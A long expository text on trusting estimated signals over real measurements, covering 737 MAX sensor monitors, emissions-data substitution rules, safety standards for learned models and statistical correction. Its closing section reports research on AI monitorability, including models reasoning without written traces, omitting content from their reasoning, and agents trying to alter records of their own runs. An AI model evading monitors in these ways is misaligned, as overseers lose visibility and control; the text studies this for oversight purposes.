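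The Boeing 737 has only two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose. In each of the two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a single faulty vane triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The modified software compares the two vanes' readings and acts only if they are within 5.5 degrees of each other, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up*. Switching MCAS off when the vanes disagree is reasonable because the aircraft can fly without it. Flight tests by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, confirmed that the aircraft remains stable and can land safely without MCAS, according to the agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

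Other systems also use the vanes, so a faulty one can corrupt the displayed airspeed and altitude and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilots' controls to warn of a stall. AviationPros' *Foreign Regulators Demand Substantial New Changes to Boeing 737 Max Flight Controls* reports EASA's concern that when two vanes disagree, the computers can't determine which is right.

Boeing's solution is an enhanced angle-of-attack system. It first appears on the 737-10, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified on 20 October 2026. Its software has five "monitors" that check whether each vane behaves as it should in particular situations. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three of them:

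- As the nose lifts at takeoff, the vane should briefly swing to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should read close to zero.
- If a vane swings to a very high angle and loses its anti-ice current, something such as a bird has probably hit it.

When a vane fails a check, the software either stops passing on its data or replaces them with a default value, so the error does not spread to other calculations. The pilots' main displays show "AOA FAIL" and identify the failed vane as left or right. If a fault gets past the monitors, the pilots can use a new switch to silence the stick shaker.

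A default value is a crude estimate that does not change with the actual angle. Like HAKUTO-R's filter, the system overrides an instrument that is still reporting, but it is safer because the pilots know which vane has failed and the other vane normally still works.

US law requires the change on the whole 737 MAX fleet, at Boeing's expense. Congress passed the requirement in December 2022, in the same provision that let Boeing certify the 737-10 without a modern crew-alerting system (Aviation Week, *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*). The law calls for a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means to shut off stall and overspeed alerts, or their equivalents (FAA, *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes*, 2025). New MAX aircraft must have both from October 2027, and existing ones from October 2029 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies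 Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

### Whether the 737-10 has a third source

Besides extra monitoring, EASA originally suggested a third sensor system to act as a "jury", but the FAA opposed the idea, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe lifts safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet* (2021). FlightGlobal reports that Boeing studied a third physical sensor and decided against it. EASA accepted that adding one to the 737's separate computers would take a lot of engineering and that no formal rule required it. It judged that better monitors and a manual switch for choosing the data source made the design more robust, even with two sensors.

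Press accounts nevertheless often describe the new system as a third source of data. Broderick (2023) uses that phrase in *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, then explains that the system consists of five software monitors that track the two physical sensors. Aviation Week's article on the flight tests describes a synthetic sensor that derives an angle from five aircraft parameters and compares it with the readings from both vanes.

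Boeing's description is probably more accurate, because it comes from the engineers who built the system and dates from 2026, when the design was complete. It includes five monitors but no separately calculated angle. The idea of a third source seems to come from an earlier plan. In 2020 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said that a synthetic third sensor would calculate its own reading (Aviation Week, *EASA Sees 737 MAX Approval In November, Says Boeing To Add Third*). A Boeing executive later described the change as "more monitors" and a switch (Aviation Week, *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests*). One of the monitors may still calculate an expected angle internally, but according to Boeing, the system replaces a faulty reading with a default value.

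If both vanes fail, a third sensor would still measure the angle, whereas monitors can at best show that both readings are wrong.

### Boeing's claim about past failures

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous generation of 737s for failures of the angle-of-attack sensors. They say the new monitors would have caught "every single one". This is good evidence that the system handles the kinds of failure that have already happened, including those in the two crashes. It is weaker evidence about future failures, because the engineers designed the monitors with past failures in mind.

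Boeing does not give the number of failures, and detecting all of a few dozen failures would be weak evidence of a low miss rate. The search could also have missed cases. A vane that jumps to an extreme angle is easy to find in old records, but the search and the monitors might both miss one that reads 3 degrees too high.

The claim also leaves out false rejections. HAKUTO-R's filter, which would have caught a broken rangefinder, rejected a working one. If the 737's monitors wrongly rejected a good vane once in 100,000 flights, three million flight records would contain about 30 cases. Boeing could publish that count from records it already has.

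A stronger test would freeze the design and then try it on failures that occurred afterwards, or on faults chosen by engineers who had not worked on the monitors. Boeing's test pilots inserted simulated failures during flights, and the monitors caught them. This shows that the system works on a real aircraft, but the result still depends on who chose the failures. Even thorough testing can miss a failure, as Airbus's software testing did before the A330 entered service.

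### Voting and false redundancy

With three sensors, software can use a majority vote to decide which one is wrong. Suppose each sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The vote fails if at least two are wrong together. The worst case is that their wrong readings always agree closely enough to outvote the correct one. The chance of this is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

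or about 0.03 percent.

Now suppose there are only two sensors, and a model calculates the third value from them. In the worst case, whenever either sensor is wrong, the calculated value follows its error closely enough to vote with it. A single fault then produces two wrong votes against one correct one. The vote fails whenever either sensor does:

$$1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$$

or about 2 percent. That is about 67 times as often as with three independent sensors, and twice as often as with one sensor and no vote.

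| Arrangement | Wrong value used | No value, person alerted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 0% |
| Three independent sensors, majority vote | 0.03% | 0% |
| Two sensors and a value calculated from them, majority vote | 2% | 0% |
| Two sensors, with an alert if they disagree | 0.01% | 2% |

The last arrangement uses a wrong value only if both sensors are wrong in the same way. If the system can safely do without the value in the other 2 percent of cases, adding an alert to the two sensors is far better than adding a false third vote.

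A calculated value won't always follow the faulty sensor. Let $p$ be the chance that a sensor is wrong, and $q$ the chance that the calculated value sides with the faulty sensor when exactly one of the two is wrong. If both being wrong always defeats the vote, the chance of failure is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q$$

With $p$ at 1 percent, the vote does better than a single sensor only if $q$ is below 50 percent. It matches three independent sensors only if $q$ is 1 percent, the same as the chance that a third real sensor is wrong.

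Taking the middle value instead of a majority doesn't help if the model averages the two sensors. If they read 2° and 22°, the average is 12°, and the middle of 2, 12 and 22 is also 12. The average of any two readings lies between them, so the system always uses the average of the two sensors, even though the display shows three values.

A calculated value can add redundancy if it comes from other instruments. In steady, wings-level flight through still air, the angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch angle minus the angle of its flight path. If the nose points 5° above the horizon and the aircraft is climbing at 3°, the angle of attack is about 2°. A computer can get both angles from motion sensors without using the vanes. But if the calculation also uses airspeed or altitude that the computer has corrected with a vane's reading, a bad vane can corrupt the calculated angle too. Engineers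 can check for this by corrupting one vane's signal, as in the input tests for virtual sensors, and seeing whether the calculated angle changes.

Physical sensors may not be independent either, as the A340 test flight showed. If two of three sensors are wrong together 0.1 percent of the time because of ice, a shared power supply or their position, the vote's failure rate is more than four times the 0.03 percent expected if sensors fail independently.

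### Rules for rejecting and readmitting an instrument

Software that replaces a reading with an estimate needs a time limit. As with a held reading, the limit depends on how fast the true value can change. The bearing can heat by half a degree a second, so if an error of 5 degrees is acceptable, the limit is ten seconds. When the time runs out, the software should check the new reading against other evidence before using it. If the reading fails the check, the software should switch off any function that depends on it and alert someone. If the function is essential, as altitude is to a lander, engineers have to provide a second independent measurement or a safe fallback before the mission.

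The software also needs **a way to readmit a rejected instrument**. If it rejects any reading more than a fixed distance from the estimate, and nothing else corrects the estimate, a real change can make it reject a working instrument permanently. One remedy is to widen the accepted range as the estimate becomes less certain. Suppose the standard deviation of a lander's estimated altitude is 100 metres when the software rejects the rangefinder, and grows by 10 metres every second. If the software accepts readings within three standard deviations, after 90 seconds it will accept a reading 3 km from the estimate.

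The software could start trusting a broken rangefinder again in the same way, so it should also check whether the rejected readings change as expected. If a lander descends at 50 metres a second over level ground, a working rangefinder's reading should fall by about 500 metres in ten seconds, while a stuck one's would stay the same. This check can't detect a constant error, but readings that pass it would give some reason to suspect a cliff instead of a failed instrument.

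Intermittent faults call for more caution, because a faulty unit can give correct readings between spikes. The software should count how often it has rejected an instrument and require a longer period of good readings each time before using it again. Rejecting a unit for the rest of the flight, as Airbus now does, is sensible when two others remain, but much more dangerous when the unit is the last one measuring the quantity.

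The operator needs a visible alert as soon as the software rejects a reading. The alert should name the instrument, show both the reading and the estimate, and stay on while the estimate is in use. On some 737 MAX aircraft, a software error had disabled the alert for disagreement between the vanes. But EASA found that the many simultaneous warnings in the two crashes made it harder for the crews to identify the cause. So the software should silence warnings that depend only on the rejected instrument and keep those that other instruments support.

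An alarm can require weaker evidence than an automatic action. If one of two gas detectors shows a dangerous level, a plant can sound the alarm at once but wait for confirmation before an automatic shutdown that could itself cause harm. Engineers should test how the software responds to broken instruments and to correct readings that look wrong, such as a sudden 3 km rise in altitude over a crater rim. A new route is a reason to repeat those tests, even if the software stays the same.

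## Limiting substitution and keeping some real measurements

An operator who can replace a broken instrument's readings with estimates at no cost has little reason to repair it, and the estimates may stay in use for months. US air-pollution rules discourage this by making gaps in the record expensive. They also let a model replace an analyser only if the operator keeps comparing the model's estimates with real measurements.

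### How US power plants must fill gaps

Many US power plants have to report the sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and gas flow in their smokestacks for every hour of operation. When an analyser fails, the operator can't leave the hour blank, because that hour's emissions would be left out of the yearly total. The federal environmental regulation *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR) therefore prescribes a substitute value.

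The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the last 8,760 operating hours with valid data. The table gives the rules for sulfur dioxide and applies them to an example 30-hour gap. The analyser read 200 parts per million (ppm) in the hour before the gap and 210 ppm in the hour after. Over the previous 720 measured hours, the 90th percentile was 260 ppm, the 95th was 290 ppm and the maximum was 400 ppm. The highest concentration the plant could produce is 1,000 ppm.

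| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap | 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | The larger of that average and the 90th percentile | 260 ppm |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | The larger of that average and the 95th percentile | 290 ppm |
| 80% to 90% | Maximum of the last 720 measured hours | The same | 400 ppm |
| Below 80% | Highest possible concentration | The same | 1,000 ppm |

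If the true concentration stayed near 205 ppm, a plant with a reliable monitor would report 27 percent too much for those 30 hours, and one with a very unreliable monitor would report almost five times the true amount. Under the Acid Rain Program, for which the government first wrote these rules, a plant must give up one allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide, so the size of the penalty depends on the price of allowances.

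The substituted value rises sharply once a gap exceeds 24 hours. At 96 percent availability, a 24-hour gap is filled with 205 ppm for every hour, for a total of 4,920 ppm-hours. A 25-hour gap is filled with 260 ppm for every hour, including the first 24, for a total of 6,500. If the gas flow is constant, the twenty-fifth hour adds as much to the reported emissions as nearly eight ordinary hours, so the operator has a strong reason to finish the repair within a day.

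Under *§ 75.32 Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* (eCFR), operators must recalculate the availability figure for every missing hour, so a long outage also lowers the figure while it lasts. If a monitor had no other gaps that year, its availability would fall below 95 percent after about 18 days of continuous operation without data, below 90 percent after 37 days and below 80 percent after 73.

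The cautious substitute value is sometimes a low one. For oxygen, the rules use low percentiles and minimum values, because a lower oxygen reading gives a higher calculated heat input. Anyone who copies this approach for an alarm needs to know whether high or low readings are dangerous.

An operator can avoid substitute data by keeping a second instrument. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a plant doesn't need substitute data for hours in which a certified backup monitor or a reference method supplies readings, and those hours also count towards availability. The use of models is more restricted. For plants with add-on emission controls, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allowed an approved model to fill gaps in nitrogen oxide data only while the monitor's availability was at least 90 percent.

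These rules protect a yearly total and would not work unchanged for an alarm. The average of the hours before and after a gap can't be calculated until the analyser is working again. It also misses any peak in between, so if the concentration reached 600 ppm during a six-hour gap, the plant in the example could still report 205 ppm. At the other extreme, a substitute of 1,000 ppm could keep an alarm sounding for weeks.

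An alarm can use **a substitute value that becomes more conservative over time**. Suppose the bearing from earlier sections reads 70 °C when its sensor fails, and it can heat by at most half a degree a second. The alarm program could assume the worst case, which after $t$ seconds is $70 + 0.5t$. This reaches the 90 °C limit after 40 seconds, and the alarm sounds unless the sensor is working again. Flight software often sets a fixed time limit for using an old value, but here the time limit depends on the last reading, so a bearing at 85 °C would get only ten seconds.

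### When a model may replace the analyser

Some plants want to estimate their emissions all the time instead of only during gaps. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) sets the tests for models used to show compliance with certain emission limits. A model normally needs at least three inputs, such as fuel flow and temperature. The operator must document how the model works and, if it is statistical, provide the data used to build it.

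| When | What the operator checks |
|---|---|
| Before use | At least 9 comparisons with a reference method at low, middle and high load, or 27 if the model has to show continual compliance |
| Every day | Each input sensor |
| In three quarters of the year | At least three 30-minute comparisons with a portable analyser or a reference method |
| In the remaining quarter | At least 9 comparisons with a reference method at normal load |

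The main measure is relative accuracy. Let $\bar d$ be the average difference between the reference measurements and the model, $S_d$ the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ the number of comparisons and $\bar R$ the average reference measurement. Then

$$RA = \frac{|\bar d| + t\,S_d/\sqrt{n}}{\bar R}$$

where $t$ is 2.306 for nine comparisons. The second term in the numerator allows for the small sample. The result must be at most 10 percent when the estimates are above 100 ppm, and at most 20 percent between 10 and 100 ppm.

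Suppose the reference measurements average 150 ppm and the model's estimates average 6 ppm lower. If the differences have a standard deviation of 9 ppm, the second term is 6.9 ppm, the relative accuracy is 8.6 percent and the model passes. With a standard deviation of 12 ppm, the relative accuracy is 10.1 percent and the model fails, although its average error is the same.

A model for continual compliance must also pass a bias test. If the average difference is larger than the allowance for the small sample, the operator must multiply all later estimates by a correction factor. For example, an average difference of 6 ppm needs no correction when the standard deviation is 9 ppm, because the allowance is 6.9 ppm. When the standard deviation is 4 ppm, the allowance falls to 3.1 ppm and the model needs correction. The differences vary less in the second case, so the same average is clearer evidence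 of bias.

These limits suit emissions accounting better than alarms. EPA requires a correlation of at least 0.8 between a continual-compliance model and the reference measurements, so a model can pass while explaining only 64 percent of the variance. In the earlier threshold example, with the alarm set at the danger level, such a model would catch only about 4 percent of dangerous readings, compared with 20 percent for the model in that example.

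The specification also limits when the operator can use the model. Each input has an operating envelope, a minimum and maximum that the operator has justified with data or calculations. If an input leaves this range, the operator must get a notification, and the estimates no longer count as valid. EPA classes a sensor outside the range as "defective" even if it works perfectly, because the model's output is unproven there. HAKUTO-R's software, by contrast, responded to an unusual reading by using the estimate instead of the instrument.

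The operator must certify the model again after it fails a quarterly or yearly comparison, or after any change that could significantly alter emissions, such as an ageing turbine, a new operating mode or different emission controls. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever ends first. Replacing an important sensor also requires a new yearly test if the replacement has a different output or scale. If a sensor fails, the operator needs prior approval to replace its reading with another estimate, which limits the chains of estimates that some patented systems produce.

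The minimum tests add up to less than eight hours of real measurement a year, or about 0.09 percent of the time for a plant that runs continuously. After a year of passes, the operator can drop to one audit and one yearly test. The operator schedules the tests, so they can easily miss start-ups, faults and other unusual periods. They can show that a model is roughly right in normal operation, but they provide very little evidence about rare events.

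### Learned models in safety functions

A safety function is an action that keeps equipment safe when a specific danger arises, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. The main general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety levels. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a new edition. Voting on the final draft of that edition's first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

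The new edition treats learned models according to a classification from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. It has three classes:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. A linear formula whose parameters they have chosen and checked is one example.
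- Class II covers AI that existing standards can't fully handle, but for which additional design and testing methods can reduce the risk enough.
- Class III covers AI for which nobody yet knows sufficient methods.

According to the report, deep-learning models probably belong to class II or III. The draft new edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) applies to class I on its own and to class II together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It has no equivalent provision for class III, although its safety levels can still apply to the hardware that runs the software.

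DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft in April 2026. A company that wants to put a neural network in a safety function therefore has to justify it using standards that are still incomplete.

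The model's role matters as much as its class. The technical report assigns level A1 to AI that can make automatic decisions in a safety system, and A2 to AI that can't, such as a diagnostic tool. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that can't affect it.

If the networks at the Priolo refinery triggered an automatic shutdown, they would presumably be at level A1. If a safety system used them only to check the analyser for drift, they would be at A2. If they only adjusted the air supply and a separate gas detector triggered the shutdown, they would be at C or D, depending on how well the two were separated. The report finds no adequate methods for a class III model at levels A to C, but at level D existing safety standards are enough for any class. A poorly understood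 model is therefore safest to use outside the safety function.

The report also suggests protecting a system that contains AI with a conventional program, which can take over when a check detects unsafe behaviour or restrict the AI's output to a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the output mostly follows the limits and the AI adds little. If the signal is estimated, the conventional program also needs its own instrument. If it uses the same virtual sensor as the AI, it will also miss the failing catalyst at Priolo.

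According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, simple limits on inputs are unlikely to detect gaps in the training data, especially when a model has many inputs. For example, a furnace might have run at full load in some training hours and with little air in others, but never both at once. If both later happened together, each input would be inside its operating envelope, but the model would have no training data for that combination.

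### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Reference measurements can be used to correct a model's estimates as well as to test the model. In *Prediction-powered inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) show how a small random set of measurements can correct the average of a much larger set of estimates. In one of their examples, a model classifies land from satellite images to estimate deforestation in the Amazon, and people check a small sample.

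Let $f_i$ be the model's estimates in $N$ cases and $y_j$ the measured values in $n$ randomly chosen cases. The corrected average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the average estimate, and the second is the average error in the sample. If the model is too low by 1.5 on average, a random sample will on average reveal an error of 1.5, whatever kind of model it is. The method therefore doesn't require a good model, but a good one makes the result more precise. The 95 percent range is approximately

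$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the estimates and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors.

Suppose a plant has 10,000 hourly estimates of a gas concentration, with an average of 20.0 and a standard deviation of 9. In 200 randomly chosen hours, technicians also measured the gas. The true value was higher than the estimate by 1.5 on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 4. The corrected average is 21.5, and its range is

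$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{81}{10{,}000} + \frac{16}{200}} \approx 0.6$$

The 200 measurements alone, with a standard deviation of 10, would give a range of plus or minus 1.4. Narrowing that to plus or minus 0.6 without the model would take about 1,130 measurements. The 10,000 estimates alone would appear even more precise, at 20.0 plus or minus 0.2, but that range leaves out the bias and is almost certainly wrong.

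If the model is poor, the original method can be less precise than using the measurements alone. If the errors had a standard deviation of 12 instead of 4, the range would be 1.7, compared with 1.4 from the measurements alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying every estimate in the formula by a number $\lambda$, chosen from the data to minimise the uncertainty. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the model. With the larger errors, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.22, and the range is slightly narrower than with the measurements alone. With the smaller errors, the best $\lambda$ is almost exactly 1.

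The measurements used for the correction must not also be used to train the model. A model usually fits its training data too closely, so its errors there look too small. For cases where measurements are scarce, *Cross-prediction-powered inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes splitting them into groups and using each group to correct a model trained on the others.

All of these methods correct an average, but an alarm depends on individual readings. Adding 1.5 to every estimate would remove the average bias but leave errors with a standard deviation of 4, so the true value could easily be 36 when the corrected estimate is 30.

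Very different problems can also produce the same average error and standard deviation. An average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 4 could mean that the model is slightly low most of the time, or that it is exactly right in 88 percent of hours and about 12 units too low in the rest. In the second case, there is probably a specific fault or operating mode that the model can't detect. Engineers should look at the individual errors and at what the plant was doing when they occurred.

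### Choosing what to measure

The correction is reliable only if the sample represents all the conditions in which the model is used. Suppose the model is too low by 0.5 during the day and by 2.5 at night, which averages 1.5 over equal shifts. If technicians take all 200 samples during the day, they will correct the average from 20 to 20.5 instead of 21.5, and the formula will still give a narrow range. A larger daytime sample would make the range narrower without reducing the error.

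A computer should choose the sampling times at random and spread them over the whole period. Two hundred samples from one week may all reflect the same weather, fuel and operating mode, and so contain much less information than 200 samples spread over a year. Samples from a single week also can't correct for drift that begins later.

Technicians sometimes cannot take a planned sample, for example because an alarm has cleared the building. If they take it the next day instead, the data leave out the dangerous hours, and the measurements are missing not at random. The plant should record each missed sample and the reason for it, and count it as unresolved instead of safe.

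Random checks are much better at finding a bias than at finding rare events. If none of 200 random hours contains a dangerous event, the true rate could still be about 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, because

$$(1 - 0.015)^{200} \approx 0.05$$

That would be 150 dangerous hours in 10,000. If an event fills one hour in a thousand, there is an 82 percent chance that all 200 checks would miss it. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks without an event, and by then a permanent instrument may well be cheaper.

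A plant can get more from each measurement by sampling some hours more often than others. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) measure more often where the model seems likely to be wrong, and weight each result by one over its chance of selection. If a plant checks one in six of the hours when the estimate is close to the alarm limit, each missed event it finds in those hours counts as six.

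A virtual sensor can report low uncertainty when its estimate is wrong, as the bearing's did when the lubrication failed. A plant that concentrates its checks on uncertain estimates will rarely measure the bearing at such a time, so some of the sample should always come from hours that look ordinary.

### Why checking only alarms hides misses

Many organisations investigate only when an alarm sounds, instead of sampling at random. These checks can reveal false alarms but not dangers the system missed, although an alarm is more likely than a quiet hour to involve a real danger. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which arises when doctors do a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly on patients whose first test was positive.

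Suppose two plants each have 100 alarms in 10,000 hours. Both investigate every alarm and find that 60 were real. The first plant also had 40 dangerous hours without an alarm, and the second had 400. Their records look identical:

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Real events among the alarms | 60 | 60 |
| Dangerous hours without an alarm | 40 | 400 |
| Share of dangerous hours caught | 60% | 13% |

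The plants can see only the first two rows. Investigating alarms more carefully would not help, because the missing information is in the 9,900 hours without an alarm.

If each plant measured 200 random quiet hours, the first would find about one dangerous hour on average and would have about a 45 percent chance of finding none. The second would find about eight and would almost certainly find at least one. Two hundred checks are therefore enough to expose a very bad monitor but not to confirm that a monitor is good. The plants could add other evidence, such as repair records, injuries and readings from a second instrument, as long as someone looks for events that had no alarm.

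Using checked alarms to adjust the monitor makes this worse. Engineers who see 40 false alarms and no misses have good reason, on that evidence, to raise the threshold. If this removes 30 of the false alarms but also 20 of the real ones, the share of real events among the alarms rises from 60 to 80 percent, but the first plant now misses 60 dangerous hours instead of 40.

### Retraining on filled values

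Engineers often retrain a model on recent data to follow changes in the plant. If the data include values that the model filled in, it is trained partly on its own past errors.

Suppose the true average of a quantity rises from 20 to 24 while the model still estimates 20. Every month, engineers retrain it on data in which 2 percent of the values are measurements and 98 percent are its own estimates. If the new average is simply the average of those data, the first retraining raises it to

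$$0.02 \times 24 + 0.98 \times 20 = 20.08$$

Each retraining removes 2 percent of the remaining error. After a year of monthly retraining, the error is $4 \times 0.98^{12}$, or about 3.1. If the engineers had used only measurements, and had enough of them, the first retraining would have removed almost all of the error.

Filled values also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the earlier threshold example, the model's errors had a variance of 0.2. If half of the values in the record are the model's own estimates, their calculated errors are zero, and the calculated variance falls to 0.1. For an estimate of 2, the calculated chance that the true value exceeds 3 falls from 1.3 percent to 0.08 percent. An alarm with a cut-off of 1 percent would no longer sound, although neither the plant nor the estimate has changed.

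Even real data can make a model overlook extreme but critical conditions. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this can happen because adding more and more common cases reduces the relative weight of rare ones. In its classification scheme, models at levels A to C may learn only during development, so engineers at least have a fixed version to test. Only models at level D may keep learning while in use.

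Under the Part 75 rules in eCFR, the percentiles and maximums used to fill gaps come only from hours with valid measurements, so the value substituted for one gap never affects the value substituted for the next. A plant can likewise use provenance flags to keep estimated values out of both the training data and the accuracy tests.

Using only measured values does not fully solve the problem. The gas sensor from the earlier example stopped reporting in half of all event hours, so its measured record contained too few events. The random reference measurements can help if they come from a separate instrument that keeps working during an event. The plant can use some of them for retraining, but it should keep the rest out of the training data to test whether the new model is better than the old one.

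## AI oversight based on stated reasoning and model-given scores

People who oversee AI systems also rely on estimated signals, which are rarely labelled as estimates. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code. Agents produce more text than people have time to read, so the monitor is often another model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one model reviews another's actions and the text it uses to plan them.

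The test from the first section also works here. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database it should have left alone. If the operating system logs every command, the log measures the commands, because it will contain the deletion whatever the agent writes about its work. But a report written by the agent could read the same whether or not the agent deleted the database.

| Signal | What it records | What overseers often use it to estimate |
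|---|---|---|
| Command log kept by the operating system | The commands that ran | The agent's purpose |
| Written reasoning | The text that the model produced | The computation behind its answer |
| Summary of the reasoning | Text from a second model | The full written reasoning |
| Score from a model | A grader's output | The quality or safety of the work |
| Benchmark result | The tasks that the model passed | The model's ability |

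Every signal in the table accurately records something, but an overseer who uses it as evidence of the item in the last column is making an estimate. Even a perfect command log has this limit, since the same command copies a database for a backup or a theft. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. OpenAI reported that agents running on its GPT-6 Astra model had tried to alter the records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

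### Why written reasoning may not match the computation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it runs a long series of numerical operations on everything written so far. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it in later steps, much as a person uses paper for long division. But the chain of thought does not record the numerical operations that produce each piece.

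The written steps can therefore be essential to reaching the answer or largely unnecessary. For example, if a model can multiply 17 by 24 only by writing 340 and 68 and then adding them, the text is part of the calculation. But a model that can produce 408 directly might still write the same two steps, and an overseer couldn't tell the two cases apart by reading them.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answers by changing that influence. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and picks option C in 10 of them. Researchers then add a note to every question that gives C as the answer, and the model picks C in 60. The note has changed about 50 answers. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only 20 of those 50, someone who relies on the reasoning will miss the note's influence in the other 30. *Monitoring Monitorability*,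 by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes this kind of experiment, called an intervention, as one of three types of evaluation for measuring how much a monitor can learn about a model.

### Evidence that the signal is weakening

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. While testing models before release, AISI has tracked several properties that monitorability depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

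One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model can therefore do more of the computation behind an answer without leaving any text for a monitor to read.

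In another test, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such an instruction. Both tests measure ability, so they don't show that a model will omit a fact. But if a model can omit a fact, the fact's absence from its reasoning is weaker evidence that the fact played no part.

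OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of these two changes. Wang and the other researchers studied how a model's design and each stage of its training affect its ability to reason without writing and its control over what it writes:

- Reasoning without writing improves as the model gets better at predicting text in its first stage of training, and also with some changes of design.
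- Control over the written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful outputs, and with training on text that other models wrote.

The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that written reasoning will become less useful to monitors as models become more intelligent. The first cause is especially hard to avoid because better text prediction is also one of the main ways developers make models more capable.

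The evidence on the second cause is mixed. An earlier study by OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and that further training after the first stage quickly made them worse at it. The newer study finds that reinforcement learning can make them better at it. Perhaps the effect depends on what the training rewards. If so, a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

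OpenAI has also measured monitorability more directly. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's published safety document for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. This is better evidence than the two proxies because it concerns the information a monitor needs to find.

### The case for continuing to read it

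Without the reasoning, a monitor usually has only the agent's actions and outputs to go on. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* finds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their records, their written reasoning still showed what they were doing. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. An agent is more likely to need to write its reasoning down when the plan is long.

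*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI currently has no promising backup for monitoring a model's stated reasoning, although the company is investing more in other methods. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes had already called this kind of monitoring imperfect, promising and possibly fragile. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using it as one of several layers of protection and wants developers to publish monitorability tests for each model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice goes further by having developers file such evaluations with the EU's AI Office.

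An overseer can keep the signal and still give different weight to what it reveals and what it leaves out. Reasoning that describes a plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of honesty, and how weak depends on how often cheating shows up in the text. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks, its reasoning reveals 80 of those cases, and the monitor also raises 99 false alarms. Among the tasks without an alarm, the chance of misbehaviour is

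$$\frac{20}{10{,}000 - 80 - 99} \approx 0.2\%$$

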